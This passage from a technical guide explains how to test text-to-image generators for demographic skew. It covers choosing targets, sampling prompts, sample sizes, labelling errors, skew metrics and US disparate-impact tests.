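Equal shares need no outside data, so they work for "a smiling person" as well as for "a dentist". They also avoid repeating past exclusion in new pictures. But the target for race depends on the number of categories, with each group getting 25% if there are four and about 14% if there are seven. Equal shares can also give a false impression of the world. More than 90% of US dental hygienists are women, yet half the pictures would have to show men. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* cites user studies in which images changed people's beliefs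 about real group shares. This can be a reason to prefer accurate shares if the pictures are meant to inform, or equal shares if they are meant to widen ambitions.

Testers can use census or labour figures as an outside reference, but generators often don't match them. The same survey cites a study in which generated images came within a 5% band of US workforce statistics for only 8 of 43 occupations. Census and labour figures also vary by country and year, and they rarely exist outside occupations. Official figures can also be a poor guide. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, use equal shares of skin types rather than US arrest records as the target for "a person suspected of a crime", because arrest records reflect policing patterns among other things.

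Their own system lets the user choose from options including equal shares, published statistics and a custom mix. If the user chooses statistics, a language model returns the shares with its sources and a confidence score. In their example for "doctor", it gives 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other, with a confidence of 0.82. A program divides the requested number of pictures in those proportions and names a group in each prompt. If the language model finds no reliable figures, the system uses equal shares of six skin types.

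Nizam and Davis record which of these targets applied, without claiming that any of them is correct, so that other people can check the result against the target and dispute the choice. This suits institutions with different needs, such as a hospital in Nairobi and a tourist board in Oslo. But they acknowledge that a user could also choose a target that excludes a group. A developer who may choose any target can always find one that the product meets, so a tester should ask for the reason for the target as well as the numbers.

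A target is still better than a general aim of more variety. In experiments with one version of Stable Diffusion, under 2% of the people in plain pictures of high-status jobs had dark skin. EntiGen, an older prompt-based method, raised this to 77.9%, well above the target of 33.3%. A tester who checked only whether dark-skinned people had become more common would have recorded a success. But with EntiGen, the average error across all 30 occupations (the sum of squared gaps between observed and target shares) rose from 0.129 to 0.378.

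Nizam and Davis measured skin tone, but labour statistics use racial categories, and there is no reliable conversion between the two. They could calculate an error for targets stated in skin tones, but could report only the direction of the change for targets from labour statistics. It is safer to state the target in the categories that the labelling step will use.

The test also needs a pass mark, which is how far a result can be from the target and still pass. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* distinguishes target fairness, which measures the distance from an ideal, from threshold fairness, which also sets a pass mark. Most of the studies it surveys only measure the distance. The pass mark has to allow for sampling error, which depends on the number of pictures. With 20 pictures of one prompt and a true share of 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points.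 A tester needs about 385 pictures to reduce it to 5 points.

For a general-purpose product, equal gender shares seem the most practical default, because they can be used even when no statistics exist for a prompt. For occupations, the tester can also report how far the output differs from workforce figures, provided the tester states in the plan beforehand which comparison decides whether the product passes.

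### How fast the prompt space grows

The lists compiled by Girrbach and colleagues include 575 occupations, 737 settings and 1,405 everyday activities. They used each list separately, but a user can combine them:

575 × 737 × 1,405 ≈ 595 million prompts

Adding 20 art styles and 34 languages brings the total to about 405 billion prompts. Many are absurd, such as a dentist mowing the lawn in a batting cage, but the count leaves out age, clothing, mood, other people in the scene and every alternative wording. Girrbach and colleagues generated 3.2 million images, which is unusually many for this field. One image for each of the 595 million combinations would take 185 times as many.

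A small sample of prompts isn't enough because skews vary from prompt to prompt. Across the five open generators in the study, women made up about 3% of the people in pictures of lawn mowing and 88% in pictures of baby care. Occupations were the most polarised category, and most of them produced almost only men. For prompts that paired a person with an object, such as a pillow or a guitar, the share of women clustered around 40%.

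Most earlier studies used fewer than 200 prompts, with no more than 20 images per prompt, and focused on occupations. Occupation prompts are good for finding strong skews, but they give a distorted picture of how a generator handles ordinary requests. Debiasing methods are also usually tuned on them.

### Templates, written prompts and real logs

A hand-written template is a sentence pattern with a list of words to fill it. It lets the tester change one word and leave everything else alone, but a short list of prompts can give misleading results. Jaiswal, Arjaria and colleagues (2026) used five prompts in *T2I-BiasBench*, only three of which involve people. For one of those three, "A doctor performing surgery in a hospital", Stable Diffusion 1.5 got a bias score of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that surgical masks and gowns reduced the measurable bias by hiding gender cues, and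 present this as a form of mitigation. It is more of a warning for testers, because they can't tell from covered faces whether a gender skew has gone away.

Language models can write more varied prompts with little effort. Girrbach and colleagues used one to fit their lists into grammatical sentences, then wrote each prompt with five different openings, such as "someone" and "a colleague". *Aligned but Stereotypical?* uses 1,024 prompts at several levels of complexity. Some name only an occupation, some add an attribute or a setting, and others are long descriptions expanded by a language model. Such prompts cover more kinds of wording, but they represent only what a language model writes when given particular instructions. They may also suit a product unusually well if it uses a similar model to rewrite requests.

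Only logs contain the prompts people typed. The best-known public log is *DiffusionDB*, which Wang, Montoya and colleagues (2022) collected from the official Stable Diffusion server on Discord, a chat platform. It holds 14 million images and 1.8 million unique prompts, many of which look nothing like "a photo of a doctor". Users strung together phrases such as "highly detailed" and "trending on artstation", and more than 65,000 images came from prompts that included "Donald Trump".

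The log comes from a narrow group of people who used the generator before its public release. Wang, Montoya and colleagues think most were AI art enthusiasts who had used such tools before. About 98.3% of the unique prompts are in English. The comma-separated style was also less common with DALL·E 2 and Midjourney, another image generator, so the findings may not apply even to other products of the same period.

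Many of the prompts also specify gender, which a neutral prompt leaves open. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (Asadchy and Schich, 2024) searched DiffusionDB for prompts that named either men or women but not both, and found that 67.8% of them named women. Users can therefore ask mostly for women even when a generator draws mostly men by default. If a tester counted all the people in a product's output, these two skews could partly cancel out and hide a strong male default on neutral prompts. A tester who takes prompts from a log should sort them into the four types before generating any images.

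The tester must also decide whether to sample from the unique prompts or from the generated images. Sampling from the images comes closer to users' experience because it gives popular prompts more weight, while sampling from the unique prompts gives one used once the same chance as one used a thousand times. The ideal source is recent prompts from the product's own users, but usually only the developer has those. An outside tester can use a public log for everyday variety, and templates for matched pairs and for types of prompt that are rare in the log.

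### More prompts or more pictures

Suppose the share of men varies from prompt to prompt, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the tester can afford 1,000 pictures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for language-model tests that applies here too:

variance of the overall average = (variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / pictures per prompt) / number of prompts

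*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same split. The variance between prompts is 0.3², or 0.09. Within a prompt whose share of men is *p*, the variance of a single picture is *p*(1 − *p*), which averages 0.5 − (0.5² + 0.09) = 0.16. The standard error is the square root of the result:

| Design | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts, 20 pictures each | √((0.09 + 0.16/20) / 50) | 0.044 |
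| 500 prompts, 2 pictures each | √((0.09 + 0.16/2) / 500) | 0.018 |
| 1,000 prompts, 1 picture each | √((0.09 + 0.16) / 1,000) | 0.016 |

With 50 prompts, the standard error can't fall below 0.042, no matter how many pictures the tester generates. The remaining uncertainty comes from which 50 prompts the tester picked.

The third design gives the most precise average, but it can't show skew on any single prompt. With one picture per prompt, each prompt comes out all male or all female, whether or not the generator is balanced. The average can also hide opposite skews, since a generator that drew only male mechanics and only female nurses could score exactly 0.5.

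Two pictures per prompt can show that many prompts are skewed, though not which ones. If a generator were balanced on every prompt, the two people would have the same gender half the time. With the spread assumed here, they would match 68% of the time, and 500 pairs would show the difference clearly. To find the skewed prompts, it makes sense to start with a few pictures for each of many prompts, then generate a fresh, larger batch for the prompts that look worst.

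The second batch has to be fresh because some prompts look bad by chance. For example, *IMPLICIT-Bench* kept 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes because the neutral pictures from Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. When it generated new pictures for 300 of the kept scenes, only 61.2% still leaned that way.

The formula assumes that the tester draws prompts independently, so "a doctor", "a physician" and "a medical doctor" shouldn't count as three separate pieces of evidence. Miller recommends treating related questions as a cluster, and found that this tripled the standard error on one reading test whose questions shared passages. Wang and colleagues adjusted their intervals for the same reason, because they had reworded 66 legal scenarios to produce 1,000 questions.

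Comparing a generator before and after debiasing is more precise if both versions get the same prompts. With 50 prompts and 20 pictures per prompt, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.063 if each version had its own random sample of prompts. With shared prompts and a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores, it would be about 0.044.

### What a clean test can support

For explicit and historical prompts, a tester can simply count failures. Suppose 300 randomly drawn prompts produce no failures. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

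(1 − rate)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which is almost exactly 1%. This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence bound. If a product receives ten million requests of this kind, a clean test is still compatible with about 100,000 failures. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure. The calculation also requires random draws from real requests. A list that someone wrote at a desk, or one that engineers have already used for repairs, doesn't support it however long it is.

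The bound applies to the average error rate across the mix of prompts the tester sampled. If historical prompts make up 1% of requests, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them. A generator could get every historical prompt wrong and still be right 99% of the time overall. To claim that a product works for each type of prompt, the tester must sample and report each type separately. For example, if 30 historical prompts produce no errors, the upper limit on the error rate for that type is still nearly 10%.

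A claim about the worst prompt is much harder to support. One bad prompt refutes it, but no random sample can confirm it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how likely each query was to produce a given bad output, even if that output hadn't yet appeared. They kept apart three quantities that a single failure rate would blur:

- the highest probability for any query
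- the fraction of queries above a chosen probability
- the chance of at least one failure when every query runs once

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if no single query looks dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries independently has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, that chance is about 63%.

Jones and colleagues then extrapolated from the ten riskiest test queries to much larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 in their misuse tests, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries. However, its data consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, split at random, so most of the unseen queries probably had paraphrases in the test set.

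Such forecasts could help a tester estimate how bad the output is likely to be for the worst prompt in ordinary use. They assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones. That assumption fails when users change their habits or deliberately look for prompts on which the debiasing doesn't work.

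## Labelling the images and measuring who appears

After writing down the prompts and targets, the tester generates the pictures and counts who appears in them. Mistakes at this stage can look just like skew in the generator. If a classifier labels one woman in four as a man, a balanced generator will seem to favour men.

### From pictures to labels

Most studies follow the same steps:

1. The tester generates a set number of pictures for each prompt, with fresh random noise for each picture.
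2. A face detector finds the people. If a picture shows several, the tester must decide whether to count them all or only the largest face.
3. A labeller assigns each face a perceived attribute, meaning the gender, race or skin tone that a viewer would see in it.
4. A program works out each group's share for each prompt and compares it with the target.

The labeller can be a person, a trained classifier such as FairFace or DeepFace, or a vision-language model, which answers written questions about a picture. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) based the design of their audit on US anti-discrimination law. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign each picture exactly one of five racial categories. The benchmark *BiasIG* (2026) uses a smaller vision-language model that was further trained on the FairFace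 photographs.

Some generated pictures are never counted. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated 56,000 portraits with eight models and replaced every picture in which a face detector found no face. They replaced the most pictures for "fearful", because several models drew people with their hands over their faces. Cartoon-like pictures were also excluded. The final shares therefore describe only pictures with a clear, realistic face.

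Images that can't be labelled matter most when they could change the result. In the surgery pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, Jaiswal and colleagues labelled 24% of the surgeons as men and couldn't label another 42% because of masks and gowns. Men could therefore make up anywhere from 24% to 66% of those surgeons. A tester should report that range along with any bias score.

Asking for a clear portrait reduces the losses. Mucher and colleagues ended every prompt with a request for one person facing the camera, with a neutral expression, in the style of an ID photo. But small changes to a prompt can greatly change who appears. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, found that Stable Diffusion generated 22.6% women for "A photo with the face of one person" and 54.8% for "A photo with the face of a person". A result for ID photos may therefore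 not hold for the same prompt without the extra instructions.

### Accuracy without a true answer

Unlike a real person, a generated person has no race or gender to report, so nobody can settle a disagreement about the label. "Accuracy" on generated faces therefore means agreement with a reference other than self-report, and the choice of reference matters.

Some researchers test the classifier on real photographs and assume that it works equally well on generated images. Others ask the generator for "a Black woman" and count the classifier's label as correct if it matches the request. This method counts correct labels as errors when the generator ignores the prompt, which Qwen-Image did in about half of the requests that went against a stereotype in *IMPLICIT-Bench*. It can also overstate the classifier's accuracy, since faces may be easier to label when the prompt specifies race and gender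 than when it doesn't.

Results from these checks vary widely:

| Faces | Labeller | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | FairFace | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| 1,832 generated faces from group pictures | FairFace | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| The same 1,832 faces | CLIP | 99.9% | 95.3% |
| The same 1,832 faces | DeepFace | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Generated portraits of women only | FairFace | 99.8% | not tested |
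| The same portraits of women | DeepFace | 76.5% | not tested |

The first row comes from Wei and colleagues. The next three come from *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön, 2026), which leaves out Latino and Middle Eastern faces. Earlier studies had found those faces hard to label, so the paper's figures for race cover only the groups that are easier to label. The last two rows come from Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), who used Stable Diffusion 3.5 in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*.

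A third approach is to compare the program with human viewers. Two members of Mucher's team labelled 300 randomly chosen pictures, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 when two raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce. The same percentage of matching labels can therefore give different kappas. If two raters agree on 90% of pictures and each labels half the people as women, kappa is 0.80. If each labels only a tenth as women, the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44, because two raters who mostly choose "man" would often agree by chance.

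The two human raters had a kappa of 0.786 with each other and an average of 0.715 with Gemini. Gemini therefore agreed with the humans almost as well as they agreed with each other, though even they were well short of full agreement. For the Hispanic category, a three-rater version of kappa was only 0.463. Of the disagreements over that category, 59% were between Hispanic and white and 33% were between Hispanic and Asian. Gemini tended to label faces Hispanic when the humans labelled them white.

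People also find some of these categories hard to tell apart. Nineteen raters in the study by Wei and colleagues identified white, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. A better classifier can't fix this if the image doesn't contain enough information to distinguish the categories.

Researchers often respond by merging categories. Wei and colleagues put Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces into "Others". *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses classifiers from Shen and colleagues, which group Latino and Middle Eastern faces with white ones. Merging makes the labels more consistent, but a tester can no longer see whether Latino people are missing. The same face can also count as white in one study and as "other" in another, so the studies' figures for white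 people aren't comparable.

### How labelling errors shift a share

Suppose a generator draws 200 women and 200 men, and DeepFace labels them at the rates that Doh and colleagues found for Stable Diffusion 3.5. It recognised 76.5% of the women and all of the men:

| Gender requested | Labelled woman | Labelled man |
|---|---|---|
| 200 women | 153 | 47 |
| 200 men | 0 | 200 |

This is a confusion matrix, a table of intended labels against assigned ones. The measured share of women is 153 out of 400, or 38%, although the true share is 50%. Teo and colleagues give the general rule, where *w* is the fraction of women labelled as women and *m* is the fraction of men labelled as women:

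measured share of women = true share × *w* + (1 − true share) × *m*

Turning it round gives a correction:

true share of women = (measured share − *m*) / (*w* − *m*)

Here that is 0.3825 / 0.765, which brings back the 50%.

Even a very accurate classifier can misestimate a group's share of the images when one group dominates. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", human labellers found that 18.6% of Stable Diffusion's pictures showed women. CLIP gave 20.3%, although it was right about 98.7% of the time on average. It mislabelled only 2.5% of men, but there were so many men that these errors outnumbered the women it missed. The correction brought the estimate to 18.7%.

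The same thing can happen with race. Suppose a generator draws 70 white and 10 Hispanic people in 100 pictures. If the labeller labels seven of the white people as Hispanic and two of the Hispanic people as white, the Hispanic count rises by half, from 10 to 15, while the white count falls by only about 7%, from 70 to 65.

Labelling error alone could in principle produce a headline finding. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace and reported that 76.4% of the people in its images were men. It argues that only an implausibly large error in one direction could explain this. But Doh and colleagues found an error that large and one-sided on images from an older model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, where DeepFace correctly labelled 51.1% of women and 99.6% of men. At those rates, DeepFace would label 74% of people as men even if a generator drew equal numbers of men and women.

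A hand check makes the result in *Newer Is Not Fairer* credible. One reviewer agreed with DeepFace on 48 of 50 pictures. With a sample that small, the error rate could be as high as about 14%, so the true share of men could be as low as about 62%, which is still a clear majority.

The correction depends on error rates that apply to the pictures under test. Teo and colleagues took theirs from real photographs and found they carried over well. Doing the same with DeepFace would be risky, because it recognised only 9.7% of women in pictures of "unhappy" people from Stable Diffusion 3.5. With *w* that low, the correction divides by less than 0.1 and magnifies any random error more than tenfold. DeepFace also did worst on Black women, recognising 58.5% of them in portraits without an added adjective. If a debiasing method replaced some white women with Black women, DeepFace could count fewer women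 than before.

Comparisons before and after debiasing are somewhat more reliable. If *w* and *m* stay the same, a true rise of 20 points in the share of women is measured as 20 × (*w* − *m*), or about 15 points in the DeepFace example. Constant errors make an improvement look smaller but can't create one. Teo and colleagues point out that some papers reported relative improvements as small as 0.32%, while the usual measurement missed the true share by at least 4.98% in a similar set-up. Errors that large are a serious problem if the error rates change between the two measurements.

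Debiasing can change a labeller's error rates by making faces more ambiguous, as some of the fine-tuning by Shen and colleagues did. A tester should therefore use a different labeller from the one used in tuning, and hand-label a random sample of images from the generator before and after debiasing.

### Skin tone from colour values

Measuring skin colour avoids having to assign a race. Researchers usually convert the picture to CIELAB, a colour system with three numbers for each colour, which measure lightness (*L\**, from 0 for black to 100 for white), red against green, and yellow against blue. Mucher and colleagues used a neural network to find the skin, then averaged the colour of that skin.

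Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, took more precautions with 3,200 pictures from two commercial generators, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5:

1. A program evens out the contrast and corrects the colour of the light, using the brightest parts of the background as a reference for white.
2. A mask keeps the cheeks, forehead and other skin, and removes the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips.
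3. The program sorts the remaining pixels into four groups of similar colours and averages the largest groups, so that shine and deep shadow count for less.
4. It matches the result to the nearest step on a standard scale, such as the ten-step Monk scale, on which 10 is the darkest.

For "a person, photorealistic", the average skin tone was 5.1 on the Monk scale for Google's model and 3.5 for OpenAI's. Part of this difference may come from make-up and lighting, because Google's model drew women 99% of the time for this prompt and OpenAI's 36%. Balestrio noticed that the women often wore blush, which the mask doesn't remove, while the men more often appeared in flat or cool light. Balestrio also cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background changed the apparent skin tone by more than one Monk step.

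Skin tone is therefore most useful for detecting large differences, or for comparing pictures with similar lighting. It also can't replace racial labels, since a classifier labelled more than 95% of the people from both generators as white even though the two generators differed in measured skin tone.

### Three measures of skew

Once the labels are in place, the tester needs to summarise how far they are from the target. Three common measures are:

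total variation distance = ½ × sum over groups of |observed share − target share|

normalised entropy = −(sum over groups of share × log share) / log(number of groups)

share gap = |share of one group − share of another|

Suppose 100 pictures of dentists show these groups, and the target is equal shares:

| Group | Observed share | Target share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
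| Asian | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Black | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Hispanic | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The differences add up to 0.90, so the total variation distance is 0.45. This means that 45 of the 100 pictures would have to show someone from a different group to reach the target. The distance is 0 when the shares match and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

The normalised entropy is 0.66, on a scale from 0 (only one group) to 1 (equal shares). It doesn't depend on the target, so it would still be 0.66 if the target were exactly the observed mix and the total variation distance were zero. It would also stay the same if the white and Black shares were swapped. Near balance, it falls only slightly as shares become less equal, so a 60–40 split between men and women still scores 0.97.

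The share gap works well for two groups. With more than two, it depends on which pair is compared, so the tester has to name the pair in advance. For example, the gap is 0.60 between white and Black dentists but 0.05 between Black and Hispanic dentists.

Total variation distance is the best default because it uses the declared target. It should appear alongside the shares, since a single number doesn't show which group is missing. Jaiswal and colleagues also report a "bias amplification" score, which is twice the total variation distance from equal shares. They treat values above 1 as proof that a generator exaggerates its training data, but the score can't show this because its formula doesn't include any training data.

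Combining race and gender in one score can also hide a failure. The method of Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön steers each person in a group picture separately. For pictures of CEOs, it raised a combined entropy of race and gender within each picture from 0.39 to 0.79. The CEOs became racially mixed, but the overall gender imbalance stayed at 0.987, where 0 would mean an even split.

### Averages that cancel out

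Opposite skews can cancel out in total variation distance when the tester pools images from different prompts. If a generator draws only male mechanics and only female nurses, the distance from an even split is 0.5, the maximum, for each prompt, but zero for a pool with equal numbers of both. The tester should calculate the distance for each prompt and then average the distances.

Balestrio's data contain a real case. Women made up 61.5% of all 3,200 pictures, which looks like a modest skew. But they made up 93.7% of the people from Google's model and 29.4% of those from OpenAI's. OpenAI's figure hides further differences between four prompts that seem to mean the same thing:

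| Prompt, followed by "photorealistic" | Men | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 0.492 |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 0.420 |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 0.137 |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.225 |

Pooling these prompts gives 70.6% men and a distance of 0.21. The average of the four distances is 0.32.

Averaging across models also hides differences between them. Wei and colleagues found that four Western models and four Chinese models had almost the same average gender mix, but the models within each group differed greatly. Some drew mostly men, while one in each group drew more than 80% women.

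Imbalances can also cancel out across pictures from the same prompt. If half the pictures of "a group of nurses" show only women and the other half only men, the count of faces will be even, though no picture shows a mixed group. For group prompts, the tester should also report how often a single picture contains more than one demographic group.

### Small samples create skew

Small samples have the opposite effect. A perfectly balanced generator draws exactly five men and five women in only about 25% of batches of ten. In 11% of batches, the split is 8–2 or worse. Because a distance can't be negative, these accidents don't cancel out across prompts. The average distance from 50% is

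sum over *k* from 0 to 10 of |*k*/10 − 0.5| × (probability of *k* men) = 0.123

So a generator with no skew at all appears to miss the target by 12 points on a typical prompt. More pictures reduce the effect slowly, roughly in line with 0.4 divided by the square root of their number:

| Pictures per prompt | Average distance for a balanced generator |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 0.088 |
| 100 | 0.040 |
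| 400 | 0.020 |

More groups make it worse. With four equally likely racial groups and ten pictures, the average total variation distance is about 0.23.

Using different numbers of pictures per prompt could produce a false finding about unseen prompts. Suppose a developer generates 100 pictures for each prompt in the tuning set, and a tester generates ten for each held-out prompt. A generator that is perfectly balanced on both sets would score 0.04 on the first and 0.12 on the second, so the debiasing would seem not to carry over to the held-out prompts. Both sets need the same number of pictures per prompt, or the scores need to be corrected for the difference.

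One correction works with squared distances, because the amount that chance adds to them is easy to estimate:

corrected squared distance = (observed share − 0.5)² − observed share × (1 − observed share) / (number of pictures − 1)

The tester averages this over all prompts and then takes the square root. For a balanced generator, the average is zero apart from random variation. Single prompts can give negative values, such as −0.017 for six men in ten pictures. The tester has to keep these, because changing them to zero would inflate the average again. If the overall average is negative, the tester has detected no skew.

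A balanced generator with the same numbers of prompts and pictures is also easy to simulate. With 50 prompts and ten pictures per prompt, its average distance would fall between about 0.10 and 0.15 in 95% of runs, so a measured average of 0.14 would not be evidence of skew.

Claims about a single prompt require more pictures. Teo and colleagues settled on batches of 400 as a compromise between sample size and accuracy, close to the 385 that give a 5-point margin of error. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reports a margin of error of 9.8 points for each combination of model and occupation, which was too wide to distinguish 16 of its 80 combinations from an even split.

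### What head counts miss

A generator can match the target for each attribute separately and still show too few people with a particular combination of attributes. In the study by Wei and colleagues, 97.4% of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5 were young, 17.2% were female and 13.9% were Black. If these attributes were independent, about 23 in 1,000 faces would be of young Black women, but only six were. For another model, FLUX, 19 were observed and 25 expected, a shortfall small enough to be due to chance.

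Two generators can also show very different people under the same label. In Mucher and colleagues' audit, the average lightness of people labelled Black was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Google's Imagen 4. Lighting may explain some of the difference, but it is large, and the prompts all asked for the same plain portrait style. If success is measured by a count by race, a debiasing method could fully meet its target for Black people by showing only those with lighter skin.

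Variety within a group matters too. Mucher and colleagues converted each face into an embedding and measured how similar the embeddings were. They define a homogeneity gap:

homogeneity gap = average similarity within a group − average similarity to other groups

In all three generators, faces labelled Black resembled one another more than faces in other groups did. The gap in similarity was 0.110 in Flux, which otherwise drew the most varied faces. The largest contrast was by skin tone in Imagen 4, where similarity averaged 0.405 among faces with a lightness below 40 and 0.183 among those between 40 and 55. But the darker set contained only 40 pictures.

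The measuring tool may partly explain why darker faces are rated as more alike. The face embeddings came from InsightFace, a toolkit whose gender classifier recognised only 58.5% of Black women in the portraits that Doh and colleagues generated with Stable Diffusion 3.5. If the toolkit is generally worse at telling darker faces apart, it will rate them as more alike than they are. A tester can check this by running the same measurement on real photographs of different people from each group, then subtracting any gap found there from the gap in the generated images.

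## Applying disparate-impact tests to generated images

After measuring how far a generator's pictures are from the target, a tester has to decide whether the gap is big enough to matter. US employment law has faced a similar question since the 1970s, when courts began deciding how unequal a hiring practice's results can be before the employer has to justify it. Its tests are attractive because they include a ready-made pass mark. But the results mean something different for a generator, which doesn't hire anyone. The federal government has also been trying since 2025 to eliminate the disparate-impact doctrine on which the tests are based.

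### The doctrine and the four-fifths rule

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, where someone discriminates on purpose, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice has unequal results. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power had required a diploma and aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements shut out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they had much to do with the work. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts that the doctrine later spread to housing and credit, and that Congress added it to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991.

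A disparate-impact case has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice has unequal results for different groups. There is no need to prove intent.
2. The employer can defend the practice as necessary for the business.
3. The person suing can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the same need.

The four-fifths rule belongs to the first step. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It compares selection rates:

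selection rate = people selected / people who applied

impact ratio = selection rate of one group / selection rate of the most favoured group

Suppose an employer interviews 60 of 200 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.67. The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. According to Mondaq, the employer must then do a formal study to show that the procedure is related to the job. The rule is only a rough guide. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

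New York City uses the same ratio in Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no answers, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The employer has to publish a summary of the audit, but the law doesn't set a minimum ratio. The employer is responsible for complying even if another company built the tool, as Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*.

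### Pictures have no applicants

Disparate-impact doctrine applies to decisions that give or deny people something, such as a job, a loan or a flat. If a language model reads résumés and decides who gets an interview, the doctrine applies directly. Zollo and colleagues point out that most generated text and pictures aren't decisions of this kind. Nobody applies to appear in a generated picture of a lawyer, so usually no particular person can claim to have lost a place. The harm is more diffuse and depends on what viewers come to believe about who does the job.

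To calculate an impact ratio anyway, the tester needs something to stand in for the applicant pool. The usual choice is a benchmark share, such as a group's share of the real occupation:

representation rate = group's share of the pictures / group's benchmark share

The test's result depends as much on the benchmark as on the images. In a hiring case, both sides can check the number of applicants, but someone testing an image generator has to choose a benchmark and could defend more than one.

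New York's rules would be awkward to apply literally to generated images. An auditor may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, because a ratio based on a handful of applicants is unreliable. In an image audit, the images are the only data, so the same exception would let the auditor ignore the groups that the generator rarely draws.

The second and third steps carry over better. An all-male set of images is justified for French kings but not for dog walkers. The search for a less discriminatory alternative also makes sense for a buyer choosing between generators or a developer choosing between settings. If two versions draw equally good pictures and follow prompts equally well, but one is less skewed, using the other is hard to justify. This comparison still requires a target to measure skew against, but it doesn't require a pass mark.

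### Two Black lawyers in a hundred pictures

About 5% of US lawyers are Black, according to a bar association figure that Mucher and colleagues cite. Suppose a generator draws 100 lawyers and two of them look Black:

| Group | Share of pictures | Benchmark share | Representation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black lawyers | 2% | 5% | 0.40 |
| All other lawyers | 98% | 95% | 1.03 |

The impact ratio is 0.40 / 1.03, or about 0.39, less than half the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. In a hiring case, a ratio this low would look serious.

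The evidence is much weaker than the ratio suggests. If a generator matched the benchmark perfectly, each picture would have a 5% chance of showing a Black lawyer, and the number in 100 pictures would vary from batch to batch. The chance of getting two or fewer is

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95⁹⁸ = 0.118

or about 12%. Put another way, a result of two in 100 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, and hence with a ratio anywhere from 0.05 to 1.4.

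The four-fifths line itself is even less reliable at this sample size. With a 5% benchmark, four Black lawyers in 100 pictures give a ratio of 0.79, which is already a failure. A generator that matched the benchmark would draw four or fewer, and so fail, in 44% of tests. The problem shrinks as the benchmark share grows:

| Benchmark share | Count that fails in 100 pictures | Chance that a matching generator fails | Pictures needed to reduce that chance to 5% |
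|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 or fewer | 44% | about 1,400 |
| 20% | 16 or fewer | 19% | about 400 |
| 40% | 34 or fewer | 13% | about 240 |

The tester also wants to detect generators that do fall short. Suppose a generator's true share of Black lawyers is 2%. A significance test that wrongly flags a matching generator at most 5% of the time would flag this one in about 40% of tests with 100 pictures, and in about 85% with 300. For a milder shortfall, where the generator's true ratio is exactly 0.8, the tester needs about 3,000 pictures to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

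It is best to report the ratio with its range, and to call a result a failure only if the whole range is below the pass mark. A batch of 100 images will rarely be enough to judge a group with a small benchmark share.

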